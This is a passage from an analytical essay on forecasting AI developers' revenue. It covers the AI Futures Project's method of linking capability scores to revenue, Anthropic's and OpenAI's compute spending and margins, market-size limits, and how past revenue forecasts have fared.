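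It then fits an exponential curve that relates ECI to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. If E is the score, R₀ is the leading developer's revenue when E was 161, and k is the number of points that goes with a tenfold rise in revenue, the curve is

R = R₀ × 10^((E − 161) / k)

In the past, k has been about 15, which implies tenfold annual growth if ECI continues to rise by 15 points a year. The group expects growth to slow soon and uses fivefold to sevenfold growth as its median for the current rate, which corresponds to a k of roughly 18 to 21.

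The next step is to guess the leading company's revenue at the moment it achieves an Automated Coder. Calling this R_AC, the curve gives the required score:

E_AC = 161 + k × log₁₀(R_AC / R₀)

The full model then simulates how quickly AI reaches that score, accounting for growth in computing power, the number of human researchers, and how much AI speeds up their work.

As a simplified example, suppose an Automated Coder would arrive when the leading company's revenue reached $500 billion. Anthropic led in August 2026, with about $65 billion. At sixfold growth, k is about 19, so the required score is about 178, or 17 points above the frontier. At 15 points a year, AI would reach that score in a little under 14 months, around October 2027. If the threshold were $2 trillion instead, AI would take nine months longer to reach it.

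If ECI rises at a constant rate, this is the simple formula with a growth multiple of six. It can also account for changes in that rate, which the simple formula can do only by changing the growth multiple by hand. If data center construction slowed and ECI rose by only 10 points a year, revenue would multiply by 3.3 each year instead of by six, and the $500 billion date would move to spring 2028. If AI started to speed up AI research, the date would come sooner.

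The group reports that all three methods give similar dates for an Automated Coder. The uplift results from Kokotajlo's forecast, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's update, are a 10 percent chance by November 2026, a median of October 2027, and a 90 percent chance by May 2031. That median is seven months earlier than in the simple uplift calculation, presumably because the full model allows progress to accelerate. If the revenue method gives about the same median, its threshold is probably around $400 billion to $650 billion, though faster progress in ECI would allow a higher one.

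That is about half a percent of gross world product, far less than the $10 trillion or more in several other forecasts. The difference is reasonable because an Automated Coder only has to replace the programmers at a single company. So a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2027 is compatible with AI revenue staying far below the size of the world economy until well into the 2030s.

The August method partly addresses the group's earlier objection that revenue trends change, because it ties revenue to capability and then models capability. But the threshold is still a guess. Uplift also gets the most weight (49.9 percent in Kokotajlo's forecast), while revenue and time horizons share the rest.

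In the fitted curve, revenue rises only when ECI rises, so sales would stop growing as soon as models stopped improving. You and Bye, however, expect revenue to keep growing for some time after that, as more customers adopt existing models. Because capability and revenue have both risen steeply since 2023, the data can't show how much of the revenue growth came from better models and how much from wider adoption. If much of it came from adoption, the curve overstates the effect of capability, and revenue could reach the threshold before an Automated Coder exists.

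The group also acknowledges that a developer can raise revenue without improving its models, either by using more of its computing power to serve customers and less for research, or by charging a higher margin. The group allows for these factors only informally, by choosing a lower growth rate. Readers of the update raised the opposite problem, that competition between several strong developers could hold prices down while their models kept improving, so that revenue would reach the threshold too late or never.

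Kokotajlo finds the agreement between the three methods somewhat encouraging because he guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the dates. The group admits that its forecasters may still have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their existing views. The methods also use the same simulation of AI progress, so an error in it would shift all three dates together. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between models built by three separate teams would be.

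The forecasters adjust the model's results. Eli Lifland lengthens the timeline to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thinks the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 is overconfident and lowers it to 60 percent. All of these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government slowing it down would not prove the model wrong.

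### Choosing which revenue to extrapolate

A forecaster also has to decide whose revenue to use. The table compares four choices from the start of 2024 to the end of October 2026 and extrapolates each to $10 trillion at its average growth rate.

| Revenue series | Start of 2024 | End of October 2026 | Average annual multiple | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.087 billion | $81 billion | 11.2 | October 2028 |
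| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $2.1 billion | $131 billion | 4.3 | October 2029 |
| Whichever of the two is larger | $2 billion | $81 billion | 3.7 | mid-2030 |
| OpenAI | $2 billion | about $50 billion | 3.1 | mid-2031 |

These forecasts contradict one another. The combined revenue includes Anthropic's, so it can't reach $10 trillion later than Anthropic's does. The contradiction arises because the sum of two exponential curves with different growth rates isn't exponential. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 11.2 times a year, the combined growth rate would soon approach 11.2. Anyone who extrapolates the combined series at 4.3 therefore assumes that Anthropic's growth will slow sharply.

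A company's revenue grows by the same factor as its market, multiplied by the factor by which its market share grows. If the market is defined as OpenAI and Anthropic together, Anthropic's share rose from about 4 percent at the start of 2024 to 62 percent at the end of October 2026. Its revenue grew an average of 11.2-fold a year because the market grew 4.3-fold a year and its share grew 2.6-fold a year.

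Anthropic can't keep gaining market share for long. Even if it took all of OpenAI's customers, its revenue would rise by a factor of only about 1.6, which is less than three months of growth at its past pace. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole market. You and Bye combine the two companies' revenue partly to remove the effect of Anthropic's gains in share.

Extrapolating from the fastest-growing company also assumes that its good luck will continue. Suppose ten developers have the same long-run prospects, but in any given year some release a popular product and others a disappointing one. The fastest grower that year will usually be one of the lucky ones, so extending its growth gives a date that is too early, even if every company's figures are accurate.

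OpenAI's revenue was growing by a factor of 13.8 a year in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. Extending that rate from $2 billion at the end of the year would have predicted annualized revenue of more than $4 trillion by the end of November 2026, about eighty times the actual figure. The combined series would have produced a similar forecast at the time, since Anthropic was still tiny. Combining companies removes the effect of shifting market shares, but it doesn't help when the whole market is surging.

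A forecast can still reasonably use the leading company's revenue for a milestone that only one company needs to reach, such as the Automated Coder. It should then use the revenue of whichever company led at each date, instead of tracing the present leader's growth back to when it was small. That means using OpenAI's revenue until early 2026 and Anthropic's afterwards. This combined series grew by an average of 3.7 times a year, well below the five to sevenfold growth that the AI Futures Project assumes. In 2026 the leader's revenue grew faster, from about $21 billion to $81 billion in ten months, or about fivefold a year. The group's assumption therefore requires the leader to keep growing at least as fast as it did in that exceptional year.

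Revenue for the whole industry would match forecasts about the world economy better. It includes Google and the Chinese developers, and it doesn't change when customers switch between developers. Exponential View's industry-wide estimate was approaching $200 billion a year by August 2026, according to You and Bye. The estimate relies partly on guesses about private companies, so the industry's growth rate is less certain than that of the two leading developers.

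Erdil's choice of Nvidia avoids this problem, since Nvidia publishes audited accounts and sells to almost everyone who builds AI. In early 2025, no frontier developer's figures were nearly as reliable. But Nvidia's revenue is a poor match for Erdil's $20 trillion threshold, which is what employers pay for remote work. Nvidia receives only the part of AI spending that goes on its chips. If employers spent the whole $20 trillion on AI instead and half of it went to Nvidia, Nvidia's revenue would reach only $10 trillion, one doubling short of the threshold, even though AI had taken over all the remote work. On Erdil's slowing curve, that last doubling takes more than eight years.

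## What would have to happen for revenue to keep compounding

Extending a revenue curve takes no account of where next year's revenue would come from. AI developers earn money by running models on chips for paying customers, so their revenue is the product of three quantities:

revenue = C × s × p

Here C is the developer's total computing capacity, s is the share of it used to serve customers rather than for research and training, and p is the yearly revenue per unit of capacity used to serve customers. For revenue to grow tenfold, the factors by which C, s and p change must multiply to ten.

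Chips, electricity and money limit C, and s cannot exceed 100 percent. Revenue per unit of compute, p, is the average token price multiplied by the number of tokens sold per unit of compute in a year. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects Anthropic's token prices to fall, the share of its compute that earns money to rise, and new chips to produce more tokens per watt.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning to question whether Anthropic's revenue could keep growing tenfold a year. Kokotajlo expected Anthropic's compute to only about triple in 2027 and again in 2028. The other two factors would then have to contribute a combined increase of about 3.3 times each year. Anthropic had grown partly by moving compute from research to customers, which it can't do forever. Once it could move no more, it would have to charge more for each unit of compute or get more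 paid work out of it.

The table shows two years of tenfold revenue growth for an imaginary developer that starts with one gigawatt (GW) of computing capacity and triples it each year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1 GW | 3 GW | 9 GW |
| Share serving customers | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Compute left for research | 0.6 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Revenue per GW serving customers | $25 billion | $56 billion | $123 billion |
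| Total revenue | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |

Revenue per unit of compute has to more than double each year, even with the developer shifting as much compute as it can to serving customers. In the second year its research compute shrinks, even though it needs much better models to justify the higher revenue. In a third year it would have almost no compute left to shift, so revenue per unit would have to triple.

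OpenAI's annualized revenue per gigawatt of total capacity shows no such rise, staying at about $10 billion from 2023 to 2025. Friar reports that capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion. Friar concludes that revenue follows available compute and that more compute would have brought faster growth. Three data points can't establish that, since higher sales also help a company rent more compute.

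OpenAI's revenue per unit of computing power fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. Revenue grew only tenfold, even though OpenAI was moving compute from research to serving customers.

### How Anthropic's revenue outran its compute

Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, much faster than Kokotajlo's argument would suggest. Kokotajlo admitted being surprised but stood by the reasoning.

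The accounts record spending on compute but not the amount of compute. The quarterly spending in the table is derived from Sacra's summary of the share filing. The figure for the end of 2025 is rougher. It is the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent in the whole year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), minus the nine months of spending in the filing.

| Quarter | Revenue | Spending on compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
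|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $2.4 billion | about $0.84 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

In the first quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 2.3-fold while its spending on compute grew about 1.4-fold. Revenue per dollar of compute rose by about two thirds, which accounts for more than half of the revenue growth. Kokotajlo was therefore right that such fast growth needed more revenue from each unit of compute, but Anthropic achieved this surprisingly quickly.

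Coding agents are probably the main reason. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue in *AI Value Capture* that agents greatly raised the value of tokens to customers while better software and hardware made tokens much cheaper to produce. The economist Brad DeLong relays their firm's estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from about 38 percent to over 70 percent within a year. A rise from 38 to 70 percent would by itself roughly double revenue per dollar of serving compute, from $1.61 to $3.33.

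Such a gain is hard to repeat. Doubling revenue per dollar again would take a margin of 85 percent, and tripling it would take 90 percent. A margin that high would encourage competitors to charge less. Better chips could still raise revenue per chip without a higher margin, but they would also cost more.

How much compute Anthropic could still move from research to customers is unclear. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The total is more than the $8.9 billion Sacra gives for all compute and infrastructure in that period, so the figures must cover different things. If the $2.4 billion is right, only about a quarter of the compute spending went to serving customers, and Anthropic has plenty of room to raise that share. Anthropic could also sell the compute its employees use internally.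 Its finance chief said this could earn billions of dollars, according to Podcast Digest's summary of an interview, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* (2026).

In the third quarter, spending on compute rose 78 percent and revenue rose 47 percent, so revenue per dollar of compute fell 17 percent. All of that quarter's revenue growth therefore came from buying more compute.

### The compute Anthropic has bought

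Anthropic bought much of that extra compute at short notice. In its amended filing, as Rijo quotes it, the company reports spending $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute total. It says this compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The extra expense, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million.

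Paying such prices suggests that Anthropic had more uses for compute than it had planned for. This is good news about demand, though the filing doesn't show how much of the short-term capacity served customers and how much went to research. Either way, each additional dollar bought less compute.

Long-term contracts should eventually lower the cost of compute. Kahn reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases rose from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion in early November and include at least $389.9 billion promised to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Nolan reports that much of the total relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure, which should let it replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity.

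A forecaster can use these contracts to estimate how much growth Anthropic has prepared for. In the year to September 2026, it spent about $21 billion on compute and earned about $35 billion, or $1.66 for each dollar of compute. Commitments worth $70.7 billion fall due in the following year, about 3.3 times what it spent on compute the year before. To triple its revenue on that spending, Anthropic would need to earn about $1.50 per dollar, a little less than it already does. To grow tenfold, it would need to earn $5.00 per dollar, far more than it earned in its best quarter.

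The contracts therefore fit another year of threefold growth well but tenfold growth badly. They don't cap growth, because Anthropic can still buy more compute at short notice if it pays the higher price.

Supply for later years also looks large. 22V Research infers from comments by the chip designer Broadcom that Anthropic will need 5 GW of Broadcom capacity in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW in total at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI memo that Epoch AI uses for its estimates.

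Over a longer period, the developers could run out of compute to take over from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

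Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of gross world product. Epoch AI thinks such an expansion would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If compute grew more slowly, progress would continue because existing chips keep working and new ones keep improving, but more of the revenue growth would have to come from s and p.

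### Falling prices and cheaper competitors

Customers pay less for the same work when a developer cuts a model's token prices or replaces the model with a cheaper one that is just as good. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million, or about 3.4 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. At that pace, prices would fall by about 13 percent a year, and Anthropic would need to sell 15 percent more each year just to keep revenue level, which is a small increase for a company whose sales are multiplying.

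Lower prices can even raise revenue. Halving the price of a token increases revenue if usage more than doubles, which may happen because agents can take on jobs that were too expensive before. According to Podcast Digest's summary, Anthropic's finance chief described a price cut after which usage rose by far more than the price fell. But Anthropic's usage was surging anyway, so we can't tell from this one case how much of the rise the cut caused.

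A price cut also needn't reduce revenue per unit of compute. If the price of a token halves while better chips and software triple the number of tokens each unit of compute produces, revenue per unit is 1.5 times as high. The danger is that competition forces prices down faster than costs fall.

AI companies compete hardest for software developers, who can switch models fairly easily. Sacra describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI and gives usage rankings from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in one week of August 2026, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But a cheap model can process many tokens without earning much revenue.

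Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek put even more pressure on prices. They publish the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), so any company with suitable computers can run the models without paying a frontier developer. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American computing firms run Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, on servers in the United States for customers who don't want to send data to China.

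Anthropic still charges much more for its better models. Sacra lists $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Customers evidently think the best model is worth a large premium for some work. A developer has to stay ahead to keep charging that premium, because once others catch up, its best model will compete with much cheaper ones.

### How large the market is

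Even with enough compute, AI companies need customers with enough money to spend. Coding agents have driven most of the recent growth, so a rough estimate of the market can start with what software developers earn. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.66 million of them in May 2023, with an average wage of about $138,000, for a total of roughly $230 billion. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a crude estimate for the whole world is $900 billion.

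Advertising is a market of similar size. The ad-buying company GroupM put worldwide advertising revenue at slightly over $1 trillion in 2024. If OpenAI captured a tenth of that, it would earn about $100 billion a year. That is a lot for OpenAI, but less than the two developers' combined revenue today.

Knowledge work is far larger. Erdil estimates that employers worldwide pay about $20 trillion for work that people can do remotely. Total labour income is about $66 trillion, based on the International Labour Organization's estimate that workers receive about 52 percent of world income and the IMF's projection of gross world product for 2026.

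| Market | Approximate size per year | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue as a share | Years to match it if revenue triples annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers' pay | $0.9 trillion | 15% | 1.8 |
| Advertising | $1 trillion | 13% | 1.9 |
| Remote work | $20 trillion | 0.7% | 4.6 |
| All labour income | $66 trillion | 0.2% | 5.7 |

Employers won't pay as much for a tool as for the worker who uses it, unless the tool does much of the work or lets the worker produce far more. If half of the two companies' $131 billion came from software work, it would equal about 7 percent of developers' pay. Employers could plausibly spend that much on good equipment. If revenue tripled annually for two more years, the share would reach almost two thirds, and AI would have to replace many programmers or multiply what each one produces.

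For knowledge work in general, Epoch AI made a simple estimate in late 2025. It supposed that OpenAI's products could raise output by 10 percent across all remote work, which it valued at about $22 trillion, and that the company could collect 10 percent of the gain. The result was about $220 billion a year. The same method can run in reverse, to find how much AI would have to raise output for the developers to earn a given revenue:

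uplift = revenue / (value of remote work × share of the gain collected)

| AI revenue from remote work | Uplift needed if developers collect 10% of the gain | Uplift needed if they collect 25% |
|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | 6% | 2.4% |
| $220 billion | 10% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 45% | 18% |
| $2 trillion | 91% | 36% |
| $10 trillion | 455% | 182% |

Developers could earn $1 trillion in revenue from AI that serves as an ordinary office tool, if they can collect a quarter of the benefit. At $2 trillion this becomes hard to believe. At $10 trillion, even if developers collected a quarter of the benefit, the average remote worker would have to produce nearly three times as much as before, or employers would need only about a third of the workers for the same output. So somewhere between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, AI would have to go from assisting workers to multiplying their output or replacing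 them, and the point at which this happens depends heavily on how much of the benefit developers keep.

These figures probably understate the uplift that very high revenue would require, because they value extra output at today's prices. If every analyst wrote three times as many reports, customers would pay less for each one. However, some AI revenue will come from consumers and from work that nobody does today because it costs too much, and wages don't limit that revenue.

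For AI revenue to match all labour income, AI would have to do much more than office work, including construction, nursing and farming. That would presumably require capable robots as well as better models. Revenue of $100 trillion is more than all the world's workers now earn, so forecasting that much also means forecasting enormous economic growth.

### Growth as a stack of S-curves

A developer can't sell to all these markets at once, because most of the customers need AI that doesn't exist yet. If growth is a stack of S-curves, each kind of work that AI becomes good enough to do adds a curve of its own. If market number i is eventually worth Kᵢ a year and is half full at time tᵢ, total revenue is

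R(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−r(t − tᵢ)))

where r sets how quickly each market fills. The total keeps growing as long as a larger market opens in time.

Suppose each market is ten times as large as the one before, and a new one opens every two years. Revenue then multiplies by √10, or about 3.2, in an average year. Average growth falls to about 2.2-fold if the gap lengthens to three years, or if it stays at two years but each market is only five times as large as the last. For revenue to keep tripling, AI must therefore reach new thresholds regularly, and each must open a much larger market.

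The market estimates suggest that this could happen once more but probably not twice. Remote work is worth more than twenty times as much as software development, so agents that could do most office work would open a much larger market. The only larger market after that is all labour, which is only about three times the size of remote work. Office work may also open in many small steps, as AI becomes good enough for accounting, then legal work, then design. Growth would then be smoother but possibly slower.

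A stack of S-curves is easy to fit to almost any history, so it is a weak tool for prediction. A flat period, such as OpenAI's in late 2026, could be the top of the last curve or a pause before the next. The model also fits OpenAI's record rather poorly. ChatGPT subscriptions still brought in about three quarters of its revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet that revenue had kept tripling each year, long after the first rush of 2023. A market for one product can evidently take years to fill, especially while the product keeps improving.

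### Progress or diffusion

The S-curves combine progress, which opens new markets, with diffusion, which fills them. How long growth can last depends on which matters more, and You and Bye leave that open.

The difference would be clearest if models stopped improving. If growth has come mainly from diffusion, revenue would keep rising for some time, as in You and Bye's scenario, where models freeze when revenue is $300 billion and the industry still reaches a trillion dollars. If that rise took five years, revenue would grow by an average of about 27 percent a year. That would be excellent for a business, but at that rate revenue would take well over a decade to reach the $10 trillion threshold.

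If growth has come mainly from progress in AI models, a freeze in that progress would end it much sooner. Revenue might even fall, since cheaper competitors would catch up and the leading developers could no longer charge a premium. AI use could then rise every year while the leading developers' sales shrank.

Revenue growth is more likely to come from a mixture of better models and diffusion than from either alone. The two are hard to separate because each new model reaches customers who are still learning to use the last one. One test would be to track customers who stay with an old model after a better one comes out. If their spending kept rising, diffusion would be the likely cause. Developers have the data for this test, but their public accounts combine all models.

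Revenue growth is more informative about timelines when it depends on models improving, because it then at least tracks the progress that forecasters want to predict. It still doesn't show whether the next improvement will come. Growth from firms slowly adopting a 2025 model is little evidence about the models of 2028.

### The feedback between revenue and compute

Revenue also helps pay for the compute behind better models, but this feedback loop is slow if sales are the only source of funding. Suppose a developer had to pay for next year's compute out of this year's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of $1.72 in revenue per dollar spent on compute, it could increase its compute spending only 1.72-fold, even if it spent nothing on staff. To triple its compute, it would need upfront outside funding.

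Suppliers and lenders provide much of the capital. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs roughly $50 billion to build, so 5 GW costs about $250 billion, three times Anthropic's annualized revenue. Anthropic avoids paying this up front by renting or leasing capacity over many years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how institutional investors lend the capital for Anthropic's systems while Broadcom and Google help guarantee the payments. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, as long as such established companies remain willing to share the risk.

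Another feedback loop needs less money. If AI speeds up AI research, developers can make better models from the same compute. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended filing, says AI may soon dramatically accelerate progress, as the company's safety policy defines it. Such acceleration would weaken Kokotajlo's argument, since better algorithms could raise revenue per unit of compute much faster than better chips do. But this is an expectation about future models rather than a measurement of current ones.

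If sales fall short, the loop runs backwards. Lenders charge more interest or refuse to lend, suppliers delay new data centers, and the developer has less compute for research, so its next models improve less and its customers have more reason to leave. A developer could hide this for a while by moving compute from research to serving customers. Revenue would keep rising while progress slowed, and the damage would appear only when the next models arrived late or disappointed.

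According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that buying too little compute sends customers to competitors, while buying too much leaves the company with bills it can't pay. He said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible.

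The numbers in the filing support this, at least for the next few years. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027. Other costs, excluding the donation charges, were running at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, so the company would lose around $12 billion. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on. From September 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. To cover those and its other costs at their present level, Anthropic would need revenue of about $140 billion a year, some 70 percent more than it has now.

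Anthropic's compute contracts therefore do not depend on tenfold growth, and slower growth would not necessarily cause a collapse. But it would probably stop the company from contracting for more compute, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has committed to buy.

OpenAI has less room for disappointing growth. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33 percent and cites a Financial Times report that the company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. It can do that only if investors keep expecting it to grow. It has already scaled back from about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments to about $600 billion of planned spending by 2030, according to Think Intelligence's *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint*.

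A serious shortfall at OpenAI could also affect its competitors. Epoch AI points out that suppliers and lenders have bet on AI paying off soon enough to cover their debts, and that several earlier technology booms turned into busts because the returns came too late. Lenders who lost money on OpenAI's data centers would probably become more cautious about Anthropic's. A bust would also make chips cheaper to rent, so a developer with cash could buy more compute per dollar and keep improving its models while its revenue stayed flat.

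## How past revenue projections have fared

Since 2024, AI companies and outside forecasters have predicted AI revenue for several dates that have now passed or nearly passed. About as many predictions were too high as too low. The largest underestimates all involved Anthropic's revenue, while most forecasts of OpenAI's revenue were within about 20 percent of the actual figure.

The developers' own projections mostly became public through leaks. Epoch AI describes a plan that OpenAI drew up in the third quarter of 2025. Hu and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on Anthropic's internal goals from that autumn, as did a Reuters newsletter, *Inside Anthropic's ambitious 2026 revenue goal*.

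Two of the outside forecasts come from widely read works. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, extended OpenAI's early revenue growth in the essay *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional leading developer called OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened. The AI Futures Project also extended both developers' trend lines to the end of 2026. The least known forecast is the median answer of 421 people to a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI helped analyze the survey.

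The table compares run-rate forecasts with actual run rates, and yearly revenue forecasts with actual yearly revenue. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was higher than the forecast.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | OpenAI's run rate, late 2024 or early 2025 | $10 billion | $5.5 billion (end of 2024) | 0.55 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI run rate of one big technology company, mid-2026 | $100 billion | unpublished, almost certainly lower | below 1 |
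| AI Digest survey, about the end of 2024 | Run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading developer's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | 1.1 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Leading developer's run rate, end of 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion so far | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2025 | Its revenue in 2025 | $13 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.0 |
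| OpenAI, third quarter of 2025 | Its revenue in 2026 | $30 billion | about $35 billion (estimate) | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Its run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | $9 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Its run rate, end of 2026 | $20 billion (best case $26 billion) | $81 billion so far | 4.1 (best case 3.1) |
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | Anthropic's run rate, end of 2026 | $100 billion | $81 billion so far | 0.8 |
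| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | OpenAI's run rate, end of 2026 | $60 billion | $50 billion so far | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Its run rate, end of November 2026 | about $62 billion | $50 billion | 0.8 |

The latest run rates are from the end of October for Anthropic and the end of November for OpenAI, so the ratios for the end of 2026 could still rise.

### OpenAI's plan and its missed target

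In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected its revenue to be $13 billion that year and then to multiply by 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, reaching about $100 billion. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, according to *OpenAI's Stunning Financial Trajectory* (2026), an automatically written article from gentic.news. This close match is weak evidence that OpenAI forecasts well, because most of the year was over when it made the forecast.

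The forecast of $30 billion for 2026 was harder to meet, but OpenAI seems likely to beat it. Its run rate rose from a little over $20 billion to about $25 billion in the first quarter, which suggests revenue of about $5.5 billion for that quarter. It took in a little under $7 billion in the second quarter and about $10 billion in the third. If its run rate stays at $50 billion, the fourth quarter will add about $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion.

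OpenAI is therefore ahead of its 2025 plan but behind its more recent one. Forlini reports that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about 20 percent below what it had expected, which implies it had expected about $62 billion. To reach that from $50 billion at the end of September, it would have had to grow about 12 percent a month. The same pace would have brought it to about $70 billion by the end of December. It would now need to grow 40 percent in one month to reach $70 billion, because it was still at about $50 billion at the end of November.

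OpenAI's expectation almost matched the $61 billion that its growth trend implied, so it wasn't reckless. The expectation and the trend were wrong by about the same amount. Landymore reports that insiders attributed the error to customers not increasing their spending.

Missing a revenue target can hurt a company even when its revenue is high by earlier standards. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that OpenAI might remain financially healthy with "merely" $50 billion in revenue in 2028, as long as it slowed its data center construction. OpenAI's run rate reached that level two years early, yet the company is now struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both its valuation and the amount it wants to raise. Forlini also reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A source familiar with its finances says it has $130 billion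 on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out. But its spending plans grew along with its revenue expectations, so investors now compare its revenue with a much higher target.

### The missing precedent for $100 billion

OpenAI planned to grow from about $10 billion of revenue to $100 billion in three years, reaching the target in 2028. Epoch AI checked this plan against the history of American companies over the past fifty years and found seven that had made the same jump in ten years or less. Their median growth during those years was 1.3 times a year, and the fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five years.

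Even doubling revenue in one year is rare for a company that already earns more than $10 billion. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had done it twice, and the drug maker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere once each. Gilead's and Cheniere's sales then flattened and declined over the next two years. Epoch AI concluded from this record that OpenAI would probably miss its target, but noted that revenue tripling each year left room for some slowdown.

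Anthropic's growth since then shows that this kind of precedent is a poor guide. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its run rate stays at $81 billion, its revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion. Revenue would then have to nearly double in 2027 to pass $100 billion, two years after being under $5 billion. Most companies in Epoch AI's sample sold cars, phones, groceries or advertisements, and their growth is of little help in predicting revenue from a product whose usefulness changes several times a year.

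The precedents may still hold for OpenAI. Its revenue would have to grow by a factor of 1.7 each year to go from about $35 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028. That is slower than the original plan required but faster than revenue has grown since September.

### Anthropic's goals for 2026

Anthropic's management underestimated the company's sales by more than any outside forecaster in the table did. In October 2025, when Anthropic was on track to end the year at a $9 billion run rate, it aimed for a run rate of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion in the best case. It passed $30 billion by early April 2026, almost nine months ahead of schedule.

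Managers may set an internal base case they expect to beat, so that they don't commit to more computing than they can pay for. Amodei has described planning purchases around a pessimistic outcome. But even a cautious company would want its best case to include outcomes as likely as another year of its past growth. Anthropic had grown about tenfold a year, yet its best case assumed that growth would fall below threefold. Another tenfold year would have taken its revenue to $90 billion.

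The goals at least show that Anthropic did not foresee the surge in coding agents a few months ahead, even though it knew its customers and unreleased models better than any outsider. Forecasters whose figures were too low were therefore not simply ignoring information that insiders had.

### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from two reports of OpenAI's revenue run rate, which was $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach about $10 billion in late 2024 or early 2025. The actual run rate was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it had reached $10 billion.

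One audit of the essay counted this forecast as correct because Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI business had a run rate of $13 billion. That reading is generous, since Aschenbrenner was extrapolating OpenAI's revenue rather than Microsoft's.

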